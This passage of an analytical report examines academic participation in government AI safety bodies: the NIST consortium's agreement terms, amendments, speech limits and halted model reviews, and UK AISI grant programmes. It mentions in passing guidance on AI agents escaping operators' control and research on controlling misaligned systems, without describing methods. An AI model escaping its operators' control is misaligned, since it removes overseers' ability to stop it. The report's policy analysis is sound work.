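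Compliance offices often apply a simpler rule. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns that a project becomes subject to export controls whenever its lead researcher accepts restrictions on publication, and tells researchers to contact the export control office immediately. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* likewise limits the exemption for fundamental research to projects without such restrictions, including any requirement that a sponsor or the government approve publication. A professor who joined a working group might find that her university wanted a plan for controlling access to her results.

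### What the working groups produced

The consortium originally worked in five areas: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content (text, images, audio or video made by AI), evaluations, red teaming, and the safety and security of models. Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland, when the consortium had more than 290 members. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes some of what they presented.

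One project concerned a voluntary template for reporting how organisations manage the risks of generative AI. It accompanied a profile NIST had written to adapt its general AI risk framework to generative AI. Such a template makes reports easier to compare, but it can't reveal a danger that a company has missed or chosen to leave out.

Members also presented work on whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They drew lessons about assessing what a model can do, working out who might misuse it and how, and designing evaluations. A third presentation assessed how to protect models that companies offer as a service, and how well safeguards prevent deliberate misuse. NIST lists these topics but not the detailed findings, and none of the presentations it describes covers synthetic content.

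It is hard to tell what academics contributed. NIST credits the presentations to consortium members in general and names only one university, Maryland, where the members met. Academics may have done much of the work, since they publish widely on evaluation methods, or they may have done little more than comment on drafts. The draft guidance for developers that NIST released in 2024 doesn't settle the question, because NIST attributed it to the institute, not the consortium.

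The scarcity of detail fits poorly with NIST's promise that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The promise could mean that members would be open with each other, which is easier to reconcile with clause 4.5. In April 2024 the journalist Todd Feathers used the Freedom of Information Act to request the agendas and minutes of every meeting, including those of the working groups. *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024) reproduces the correspondence, in which NIST eventually sent him documents. Outsiders would have no such right to request the minutes of a purely private consortium.

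Academics could also advise the US institute without joining the consortium. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) describes a meeting that September where academics from several countries gave feedback to the US institute's leaders and staff. A professor who mainly wanted to tell the government what its tests were missing might have found such a meeting more useful than a year of membership, though she would have had less chance to help write the tests.

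### Whether members could test unreleased models

There is no public record of a university gaining access to an unreleased model through consortium membership, and the institute's arrangements make it unlikely that any did. The institute got early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI through separate agreements, which NIST announced in August 2024. Both companies were already in the consortium, so their membership evidently did not give the institute the access it wanted, let alone give it to the other members.

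Clause 4.6 also excludes from the consortium's work any model test that raises national security concerns. These include some of the tests for which access to an unreleased model matters most, such as tests of whether the model would help someone plan a chemical attack. Consortium members could still discuss how to design such tests, as the work on chemistry and biology shows.

In late 2024 the institute set up another body for sensitive testing, the TRAINS Taskforce, to study the national security risks of AI models. Its initial members, according to MeriTalk, came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. No university was among them. A few university employees may have been involved through national laboratories that universities help to run, but not because their universities belonged to the consortium.

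NIST invited members to contribute models as well as expertise, so a developer could in theory have lent an unreleased model to a working group. The developer would then have had to trust a group that included its competitors.

The exclusion in clause 4.6 makes the delay in clause 4.5 harder to justify on security grounds. If the consortium avoids the most sensitive tests, most of what remains should be safe to publish. For example, a finding that a common benchmark is unreliable does little to help an attacker and could keep many people from trusting a misleading score.

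### The six tests applied

The results below apply only to work that a university does under the consortium's research plan.

| Test | Independent of developers? | Independent of the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Partly: developers can argue for their preferences, but NIST decides | No: NIST's manager has the final say |
| Access | No: developers decide who may use unreleased models | Yes for public models, which members can get without NIST |
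| Method | Partly: developers help to write the methods | No: NIST's manager can overrule the group |
| Release | Yes, if the review only removes proprietary information | No: members must wait for NIST to publish |
| Payment | Yes | Yes: the university pays its own costs |
| Ending | Yes: no single developer can expel a university | Mostly: NIST can end membership, but no salaries depend on it |

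The university is financially independent of both sides, an advantage few other ways of working with a government institute offer. In return, it supplies its own staff time, and it still controls neither the research question nor the publication of results. A professor would have more control over her work if a funder covered its full cost but let her choose her topic and publish freely.

The developers' influence is harder to judge because it depends on how the groups behave. If a company's engineer proposes a scoring method that happens to suit the company's models, a well-informed academic can object and NIST can agree with her. If nobody else in the group has time to check the proposal, it may pass. The final document would carry NIST's authority either way, and a reader could not easily tell whether anyone had checked the scoring method.

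A university can leave on 30 days' notice under clause 6.2. NIST can also change the terms. Under clause 6.1, it must offer every member the same amendment, and it terminates the membership of those who don't sign. It offered new terms in 2025 and again in 2026. A university that wants a right to publish after 60 days can't negotiate one just for itself, because NIST would have to give the same right to more than 200 other members.

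A university that leaves loses no income but may lose some prestige. South Dakota announced that it was the only member in its state, and the president of the University of Texas at San Antonio said that the university's role affirmed its commitment to expanding its work on AI. A university that has used its membership to attract staff or support a grant application might accept an amendment it disliked rather than leave.

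## What the government can change after a university has joined

The universities that joined the NIST consortium in 2024 signed up to an AI safety programme begun under President Biden. The Trump administration has since rewritten the programme, limited what members may say about it and, according to press reports, stopped the US institute from publishing its reviews of AI models. NIST needed members' signatures to change their agreements, although it can end the membership of any organisation that refuses to sign. The administration could stop publication without members' consent.

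### The research agenda

In March 2025 NIST sent members an amended research agreement, described in EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*, a reprint of a WIRED report. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It dropped work on tools to label AI-made content and trace where content came from. It also asked one working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

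Studying ideological bias is reasonable. WIRED cited research showing that political bias in AI can affect both liberals and conservatives, including a 2021 study that found Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views. The request to expand America's position is more troubling because it gives the people designing a test a reason to prefer one result. If American models did badly on a new test and Chinese models did well, the working group would have failed at its stated purpose even though the test was sound.

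The new wording may have changed little in practice. WIRED could not establish whether it would affect most members' research, or whether the White House had helped to write it. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked with the institute, said the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House. She said she wasn't surprised NIST had to rewrite the plan "to continue to exist". NIST had recently lost dozens of staff to the administration's cuts. Its public description of the consortium changed more slowly than the contract. In answers for members updated in June 2025, NIST still promised a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI".

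The administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations use this voluntary guide to identify and manage AI risks, and the consortium was set up partly to put it into practice. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the plan also recommended using the consortium to develop measurements that would promote AI development. NIST acted on this recommendation on 29 May 2026, when it renamed the consortium and announced six task groups.

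| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation "zero drafts" | Write early drafts of standards for judging whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use, then submit them to the industry-led standards process |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Help build tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in NIST's ARIA programme |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify the main gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation science |
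| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations (BENGAL) | Look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| Documentation cards | Design templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share new approaches to measurement and evaluation that bear on chemical and biological security |

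Some of the earlier work will continue. The BENGAL group will study misinformation, even though the administration wanted the word removed from NIST's risk framework, and another group will still work on risks. But synthetic content and red teaming, two of the consortium's five original areas, no longer have groups of their own. A university that joined to study how people can recognise AI-made images would struggle to find a suitable group.

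The purpose of some research has also changed. NIST will run BENGAL with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and NIST says the goal is to let analysts use language models confidently for intelligence work. Many academics would be happy to help with that, but others might not have joined a consortium on AI safety if they had known it would include intelligence work. They can probably stay out of the BENGAL group, since members have previously chosen which groups to join. South Dakota's principal investigator, for example, planned to join four of the original groups.

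NIST (2026) wrote in the official notice of the changes that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments reflecting the consortium's "refocused direction", but its press release said they must sign. Further changes may not need an amendment, because NIST tells applicants that the consortium's activities can change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". It also tells them that members will receive the complete list of activities and their goals. It does not promise the public this list, although it once said the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

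NIST must also approve changes to a university's team. In answers published for members in July 2026, NIST says the agreement must name everyone who contributes, even informally or briefly. A professor can't give a new doctoral student consortium work until NIST returns a signed amendment naming the student. This may be only paperwork, and there is no sign that NIST has used it to exclude a critic, but it gives the government some control over who does the research as well as what they study.

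No university is on record as refusing either amendment, leaving the consortium because of one, or objecting in public. NIST put the membership at more than 290 in December 2024 and more than 280 in May 2026, but these figures are too rough to show that any member left. The lack of public objections is weak evidence that universities approved, because a university that disliked the new terms could decline to sign and let its membership end without an announcement. One researcher who spoke to WIRED criticised the March 2025 changes but asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. WIRED did not say whether that person worked at a university.

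The administration's case for changing the agenda rests on its mandate from voters. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Any elected government is entitled to set the priorities of a public research programme, and the agenda Trump replaced also came from a presidential order. A later president could restore "AI fairness" in the same way. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, notes that tension between science and politics is not new at NIST, despite its apolitical reputation.

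The researcher who spoke anonymously to WIRED warned that the new priorities could let algorithms discriminate by income or other characteristics without anyone checking them. That is a good reason to think the policy is wrong, but it doesn't show that the government lacked the right to adopt it. A university can still study discrimination outside the consortium at its own expense.

A government's electoral mandate is a weaker justification for editing the risk framework than for spending nothing on misinformation, which is a choice about priorities. Elections give governments the authority to decide what to do about a danger, but they can't settle whether the danger exists. A hospital or bank that uses NIST's framework as a checklist will assume that experts chose the risks in it, so if officials remove one for political reasons, users may conclude that it isn't a risk. Academics who help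 write such documents have a reason to care about this, because their reputations help persuade readers that the contents are sound.

### What members may say

The original agreement included a description of the consortium that members could use publicly without NIST's approval. Members said much more than this in press releases and in the statements that NIST collected.

The 2026 amendment is much stricter. According to NIST, it limits members' public statements about the consortium to three set sentences. The first says the member is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science that will promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The second says NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service, and the third refers readers to two official notices. NIST adds that "any further public statements should not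 be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" if it learns of any. NIST does not say what action it would take, but it can end a university's membership.

Several of the universities' statements from 2024 would break this rule. South Dakota could not announce that it was the only member in its state, and Carnegie Mellon could not describe the consortium as a platform for conversations about safe AI. NIST was answering a question about whether a member could write on LinkedIn that it was excited to belong, and the set text does not allow that either.

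Members may share published information on social media only if it originally came from NIST, which says it encourages them to repost its announcements. A professor could therefore share NIST's press release about the renaming, but apparently not FedScoop's article on the same event, which noted that NIST had not released records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

NIST also asks any member planning "an external piece, such as an Op-Ed" to send in the draft, which consortium staff and the public affairs office will "review and clear". It gives no deadline for a decision, no grounds for refusal and no way to appeal. A newspaper might want an article on a new AI law within two days, so a slow answer could have the same effect as a refusal.

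NIST does not say whether this requirement applies only to op-eds about the consortium. Read literally, it would cover an economist at a member university who wanted to write about tariffs, which NIST can hardly have intended. The answer directly follows others about publicity for the consortium and NIST's AI work, so it probably covers only articles on those subjects. It is less clear whether a computer scientist on the university's consortium team would need clearance to criticise the government's AI policy without mentioning the consortium. She has a good argument that she would not, but NIST has not said so.

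NIST doesn't mention research papers either. An honest paper published after the delay set in the original agreement would have to explain how the consortium collected its data and what the working group did, which goes well beyond the set text. A specific clause on research results would normally take priority over a general limit on publicity, so the paper is probably allowed. It is harder to predict how NIST would treat a separate study that used none of the consortium's data and concluded that one of the consortium's templates was useless.

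It is also unclear whom the rule binds. The university signs the agreement, and the set text describes what the university is doing. But NIST also requires the agreement to name the individuals who take part, so it could reasonably expect them to follow the rule in their professional statements. It would have a much weaker case against a historian at the same university who wrote an article attacking the consortium but had never worked with it. Even for named participants, it is unclear whether the rule covers personal social media accounts.

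These published answers are NIST's guidance on the amendment, but the amendment's wording would decide a contractual dispute. If NIST can end a university's membership anyway, lawyers at a cautious university will probably tell professors to follow the guidance even where the contract is narrower. A university could ask NIST to confirm in writing that the limit does not cover research papers or personal opinion. There is no public record of NIST punishing a member under the rule, but a rule this vague can discourage people from speaking even if NIST never enforces it.

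NIST has a legitimate interest in stopping companies from using membership as an advertisement. A developer might suggest that its model had passed a government test when it had only sent an engineer to meetings. The disclaimer in the set text addresses that danger. NIST could prevent it without approving academics' opinion articles, through a much narrower rule that banned claims of endorsement and required members to say that they were speaking for themselves.

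An electoral mandate doesn't justify the rule either. An elected government decides what its officials say on its behalf, but a professor at a member university doesn't speak for it. NIST also doesn't pay her, so the government can't argue that it is only controlling speech it funds.

Membership is voluntary, the limit probably covers only one subject, and a member remains free to publish most of its research on AI. But members know more about the consortium's work than anyone else outside government. Suppose NIST's manager overrules the academics in a working group and adopts a scoring method that favours one company's models. Under the rule as NIST explains it, the academics could complain within the consortium but could not tell a newspaper. UNESCO's description of academic freedom includes the right to criticise one's own institution, and it would be odd if a professor could criticise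 her own university but not a government consortium it had joined.

The rule also fits poorly with the administration's stated concern for free expression. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) quotes a White House statement from June 2026 that rejected government oversight of AI models because it would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". NIST published its guidance on members' statements less than two months later.

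### The halt to public model reviews

Until the summer of 2026 the US institute published some of its evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The institute could still test models and share its findings within government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

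The officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not give the Journal a public explanation, and its spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The reported reason for the pause therefore comes from anonymous sources. The pause itself is better established, because later reporting also found that the institute had stopped publishing.

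President Trump had signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It creates the voluntary scheme for early access to models and directs the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. These agencies also decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. An academic who wants to know how a model performed would therefore depend on an intelligence agency's judgement. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

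Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the letter on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported a role for the NSA and agreed that the government must protect critical infrastructure. But he argued that published findings help later researchers, and praised the institute for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them. He asked the officials to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". The objection is significant because it came from the president's own party, but Budd's wording would let officials withhold whatever they considered too sensitive.

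The classified testing scheme moved forward in August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others, but did not reveal how they would evaluate models. The standards are classified, and the executive order requires nondisclosure protections for models that companies submit. The scheme excludes open models, which anyone, including academics, can download and examine. Academics may never learn what the government tested in a closed model or what result would have concerned it.

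Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government first responded with 132 pages in which nearly everything of substance was blacked out. They revealed little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, argues that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and make mistakes more likely. In September she expected to agree a timetable with the government for releasing more records.

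Officials sometimes withhold research without being ordered to. Near the end of the Biden administration, NIST finished a report on an exercise in which researchers had red-teamed several AI systems. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST never published it, and that people familiar with the matter blamed a fear of clashing with the incoming administration. If they were right, the prospect of a new government was enough to keep the results from the public. Academics and other researchers give their time to such exercises partly because they expect others to learn from the findings.

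### Whether publication has resumed

The institute has returned to publishing guidance. On 16 October it issued ten practices, written with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. They include building ways to shut an agent down quickly and using independent outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 24 November the institute released a draft for public comment, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example in making a dangerous chemical. Academics can comment until 22 February 2027, whether or not their universities belong to the consortium.

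Neither document is a review of a particular model, and there is no public sign that those reviews have resumed. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), published on 8 November, states that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad if "research" includes guidance, but it is consistent with the continued absence of model reviews. Members of Congress began asking in August about the missing reports.

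The Associated Press also reports, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that the institute's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, with a better-funded institute testing more models and the White House deciding which results to release.

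Security is a good reason to keep some results secret, but it does not obviously justify halting every public review, including those that contain nothing dangerous. A report explaining how to make a model write working attack code could help criminals, and even a short statement that one model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in power grids might tell them which model to use. Any responsible government would withhold such details, at least until the developer had fixed the problem.

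The institute's partnership with Scale AI shows that some sensitive testing can produce public results. On 28 October, Scale published scores from DualChem, the chemistry test it had built with the institute, without revealing the questions. FedScoop reports that models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly two-thirds. A test of an unreleased model with its safeguards removed is more sensitive, so publishing only the scores might not always be safe. It would still be safe in many cases, and an official could decide case by case.

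Secrecy also makes the government's tests harder to correct. Suppose a classified benchmark requires a model to break into a computer system, but an accidental fault in the system makes every attempt fail. Officials would conclude that the model was harmless. Academics find such faults in public benchmarks by running the tests themselves, but they could run this one only with security clearances and an invitation. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish its general method, the number of tests and the standard it applied, which would let outsiders spot some mistakes.

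The reported halt applied to the institute's own reviews, and there is no evidence that it has delayed a paper by a consortium member. But if officials told NIST to hold back a consortium report on unreliable benchmarks, for example, every university that had contributed would also have to hold back its own results, even though none had received government money or handled a classified document.

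## UK AISI research grants and who decides on them

Universities in the NIST consortium pay for their own work, but UK AISI gives academics grants. These can cover the salary of a researcher whom a university department could not otherwise hire. In return, the institute and its parent department, DSIT, help decide which research goes ahead, and DSIT's standard agreement lets it change or end a project that has already started.

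### Three programmes

The institute's first scheme was the Systemic AI Safety Grants. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a Q&A for applicants, gives the aim as protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI, mainly over the next two to five years. For example, a researcher might study how a hospital would catch an AI system's mistakes, rather than try to train a system that makes fewer. Each project needed a leader based in Britain, and up to 30% of the money could go to partners abroad.

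Of the 20 projects that the AI Security Institute lists for these grants, 17 involve at least one university. Oxford and Edinburgh each take part in three. The other grants went to the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI and data science), a company called Newtons Tree, and a partnership that includes the workplace safety regulator's science centre. No grant could exceed £200,000, so the 20 together cost at most £4 million.

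The £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is closer to the institute's own testing work. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, it offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on unsolved problems such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards. Academics and non-profit organisations in any country could apply. The budget would cover 25 grants at the maximum size or 100 at the minimum. While the fund was open, UK AISI revised its list of priority topics to match its research agenda more closely, though applicants could still propose other subjects. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, gives the closing date as 1 August 2025.

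The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and research on controlling systems that don't. Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere could apply, usually for between £50,000 and £1 million. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first winners, chosen from more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winning projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

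| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | 60 |
| Success rate, all applicants | Under 7% | Under 8% |
| Success rate, shortlisted applicants | 24% | 59% |
| Average award | At most £200,000 | About £450,000, if the round used the full £27 million |

The Alignment Project's average is uncertain because official accounts of the £27 million differ. In February the government called the money "now available" and said a second round would open in the summer, which suggests some of it remained unspent. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute and its partners awarded more than £27 million in the first round alone. The total may include computing time as well as cash.

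The second round has not gone ahead as planned. By mid-August applications were closed, and UK AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. This makes it hard for a professor to build a research group around the subject, because a single grant can pay for a few months of somebody's time but doesn't allow her to promise that person a second year.

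Many of the grants are short. The institute recommended six to 24 months for Alignment Project research in general, and four to six months for the research it funds directly. A university can easily spend the first two or three months recruiting a researcher, so the institute let applicants ask for a later start. It would pay for a doctoral student's work on the project but not for a full four-year doctorate.

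### What the university projects study

Most of the Systemic grants concern a particular use of AI. Researchers from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology are studying models that can work out where someone took a photograph. A stalker could use such a model to find a victim's home from a picture posted online. The team plans to assess the risk and look for ways to reduce it. Other university teams are placing AI agents in games to see whether they start to compete or collude without being designed to. If two shops used AI agents to set prices, for instance, the agents could learn to keep them high.

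These projects overlap with model testing, but the researchers can do them on public models. No university project's title mentions pre-deployment testing.

The two university projects that UK AISI describes in its Alignment Project announcement are further from testing. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, with their colleagues, are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to AI. They will model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and what drawbacks this has. They will also study what a system should remember. Unlike a human employee, an AI system can be made to forget something completely, which may give designers new ways to control it.

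Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal settings during training. Many settings can produce a model that performs well, and with current optimisers it is hard to predict which ones training will reach. With their alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, researchers can calculate in advance how likely training is to reach different settings. The team will test it at a larger scale and try a change to the model's design that may speed up training. They also want to find out whether they can use this predictability to steer training towards well-behaved models.

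Both projects are research into how to build or manage AI systems, and a successful optimiser would be useful to the companies that build them. Neither assesses a company's product or the government's AI policy.

Some of the Systemic grants could lead to criticism of public bodies. Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin are studying the safety of AI in the public sector, and another project is about the risks of local councils using AI to make decisions. An Ulster University team is studying AI agents in judicial decision-making. The government would have had little reason to fund these projects if it wanted only flattering research. Its willingness to accept criticism would be tested more if one of the projects showed, for example, that a system promoted by ministers had treated people unfairly.

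### Where peer review ends

UK AISI makes the final choice in the Systemic programme, but outsiders do most of the assessment. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation, ran the process. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. More than 150 reviewers from outside UKRI and UK AISI cut the applications to 82. The organisers had reserved the right to make part of this cut at random, which some funders do when reviewers can't reliably distinguish between many good proposals.

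An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged the 82 proposals on merit and potential impact. Peer review ended with the panel's recommendations, and UK AISI chose the 20 winners based on those recommendations and the programme's objectives. The announcement does not include the panel's ranking, so unsuccessful applicants can't tell whether the panel or the institute rejected them. An official could pass over a well-rated project they disliked and say that the programme needed a better balance of subjects.

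UK AISI staff have the most influence over Alignment Project grants at the first stage. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), its Research Sponsors, who are experts at the institute, judge the quality of initial proposals. A panel independent of the sponsors then assesses only the shortlisted applications, and a selection board makes the final decisions. The first stage removed about 700 applications and the second only 41, so roughly 94% of rejections came before the independent panel's review.

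Each shortlisted applicant also spends three or four weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor, who can advise on its scope, methods and budget. This helps mathematicians and economists who are new to AI safety, a group the project is meant to attract. But only one in eight applicants is shortlisted, and those who are will be unlikely to ignore the sponsor's advice. Sponsors do not sit on the final panel, so they cannot vote on proposals they helped to write. After the award, researchers typically have a monthly call with their sponsor.

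The Challenge Fund uses the same two stages. UK AISI decides which initial proposals are suitable to continue, and its Research Sponsors help shortlisted applicants refine their plans. UK AISI's description of the fund mentions no group comparable to the 150 outside reviewers.

The sponsors who choose which proposals to fund are experts at the institute, not ministers, and they may judge a technical proposal better than a reviewer from another field would. But they could share the narrow outlook that Kalkar and colleagues warn of among evaluators, since UK AISI's technical staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

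### The Haldane principle

British governments have long accepted that ministers should not pick individual research projects. This is the Haldane principle, named after Lord Haldane, who chaired a committee on the organisation of government in 1918. Section 103 of the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to it when they give money or directions to UKRI. The Act describes it as the principle that it is best to decide on individual proposals after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review.

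The section 103 duty does not apply to a department that awards research grants itself. DSIT's published standard agreement for the Alignment Project research it funds relies on section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets ministers pay for scientific research directly. A minister could choose every recipient of such a grant without breaching section 103, though there might be other legal objections.

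The position of the Systemic grants is less clear because UKRI paid them out. If DSIT supplied the money through an ordinary grant to UKRI, ministers would have had to consider the Haldane principle first. The process probably satisfied the principle anyway, because 150 reviewers and a panel evaluated the proposals before UK AISI chose. The Act calls for an evaluation before the decision but does not say that the evaluators must make it.

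There is also a good argument that the principle was never meant for all public research. Haldane's committee distinguished research that a department needs for its own work, which the department could supervise, from research for general use. For example, a transport ministry that wants to know whether a bridge is safe should not have to wait for an academic to propose the study. UK AISI's grants serve both purposes, because the institute wants tools that government can adopt quickly and also wants to establish a new field of research. Academics have a stronger claim to decide how a field should develop.

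### Money from AI developers

The Alignment Project's backers include several companies whose models its researchers might study. UK AISI lists the following funders besides itself:

- **AI and cloud companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- **Public bodies:** Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes, UKRI, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).
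- **Research organisations, philanthropies and investors:** the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. At the average of £450,000 per project, that would pay for about 12. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services would supply dedicated computing power, which would let academics run experiments that few universities could afford.

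According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen and would only let the programme support more of the teams that had passed its checks. The timetable makes this plausible for the first round. UK AISI had planned to tell applicants the results by 19 November 2025, three months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. If the institute kept roughly to its plan, it had judged the proposals before OpenAI's support became public.

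However, the programme's rules do not guarantee the same distance in future. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already funders when the first round opened, so the rule applied to them. The announcement of the winners does not show whether either company used it.

Funders may also issue their own grant agreements, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*, so a university that wins an Alignment Project award may sign DSIT's standard terms or another funder's. Under the published rules, a developer could apparently pick a project from the shortlist, pay for it and set the conditions. The government would then have found and checked the applicants but done little to protect the winner from the developer.

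Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory common fund for evaluators, which would protect researchers more than the Alignment Project's voluntary contributions do. A developer annoyed by a few projects could decline to contribute again, and UK AISI would know this when it chose the next group of projects.

A developer can also influence research by choosing which subjects to fund. Companies that build AI systems want those systems to follow instructions, so alignment research serves their interests as well as the public's. They have less reason to fund research on whether their products should be sold or whose jobs those products eliminate. The Alignment Project accepts work on policy and governance if it fits the project's priorities. A proposal to study compulsory limits on AI development might fit, but some of the companies that would be asked to help pay for the study would also be subject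 to those limits.

UK AISI says the project's advisers guide its direction and research focus. Some of them have ties to developers or to grant winners. Transformer notes that Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University sits on OpenAI's board, and the government lists Sydney Levine's employer as Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 awards. The institute considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, and there is no sign that Bengio judged LawZero's proposal. Even so, an outsider might fairly wonder whether LawZero competed on equal terms, a problem auditors call a lack of independence in appearance.

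### Publishing, speaking and lobbying

Universities own what their researchers produce under the Systemic grants, but they must make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence. The NIST consortium agreement, by contrast, makes members wait for NIST to publish first.

The Alignment Project's rules on publication are less definite. When an applicant asked whether publications would need approval, UK AISI answered that it would settle any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the project. It told researchers to check with the funder before releasing results. A university would want the publication terms in writing before it signed, particularly if a doctoral thesis depended on the work.

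DSIT's own agreement for the project is fairly generous about publication. It does not generally require a university to ask permission before publishing research, and it allows grant money to be spent on publishing and publicising results. The confidentiality clause is less clear. It defines confidential information to include anything the parties develop during the project, but the duty of secrecy covers only information that belongs to DSIT, and the university owns the material it produces. The duty therefore probably does not cover the university's own findings, although ownership would be harder to establish if a Research Sponsor had helped to design the experiment.

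The government receives a permanent, free licence to use the material in support of other projects. It can reproduce the material, pass the licence on to others and sell products that contain the work. The licence is not exclusive, so the university can still use and publish the work. This makes little practical difference for most academic papers, but it matters more for a software tool that the researchers hoped to turn into a business.

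Researchers must acknowledge DSIT in presentations and other material about the project, and any publicity must carry its logo. DSIT may use information from their applications and progress reports to promote the grant. Readers benefit from knowing who paid for the research, but the logo can also make an independent study look like an official one. The agreement does not stop researchers from saying that the conclusions are their own.

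The rules on lobbying grew out of a dispute in 2016. That February the Cabinet Office, which sets grant rules across government, announced a clause to stop recipients from spending grants on attempts to influence Parliament, the government or political parties. Ministers objected to charities using public money to lobby for new policies or more funding. Scientists pointed out that the clause could also stop a publicly funded researcher from telling MPs that a policy was failing. In April the science minister, Jo Johnson, said the government did not intend the clause to cover research council grants. The Cabinet Office suspended the clause days before it was due to take effect and replaced it with new grant standards in December.

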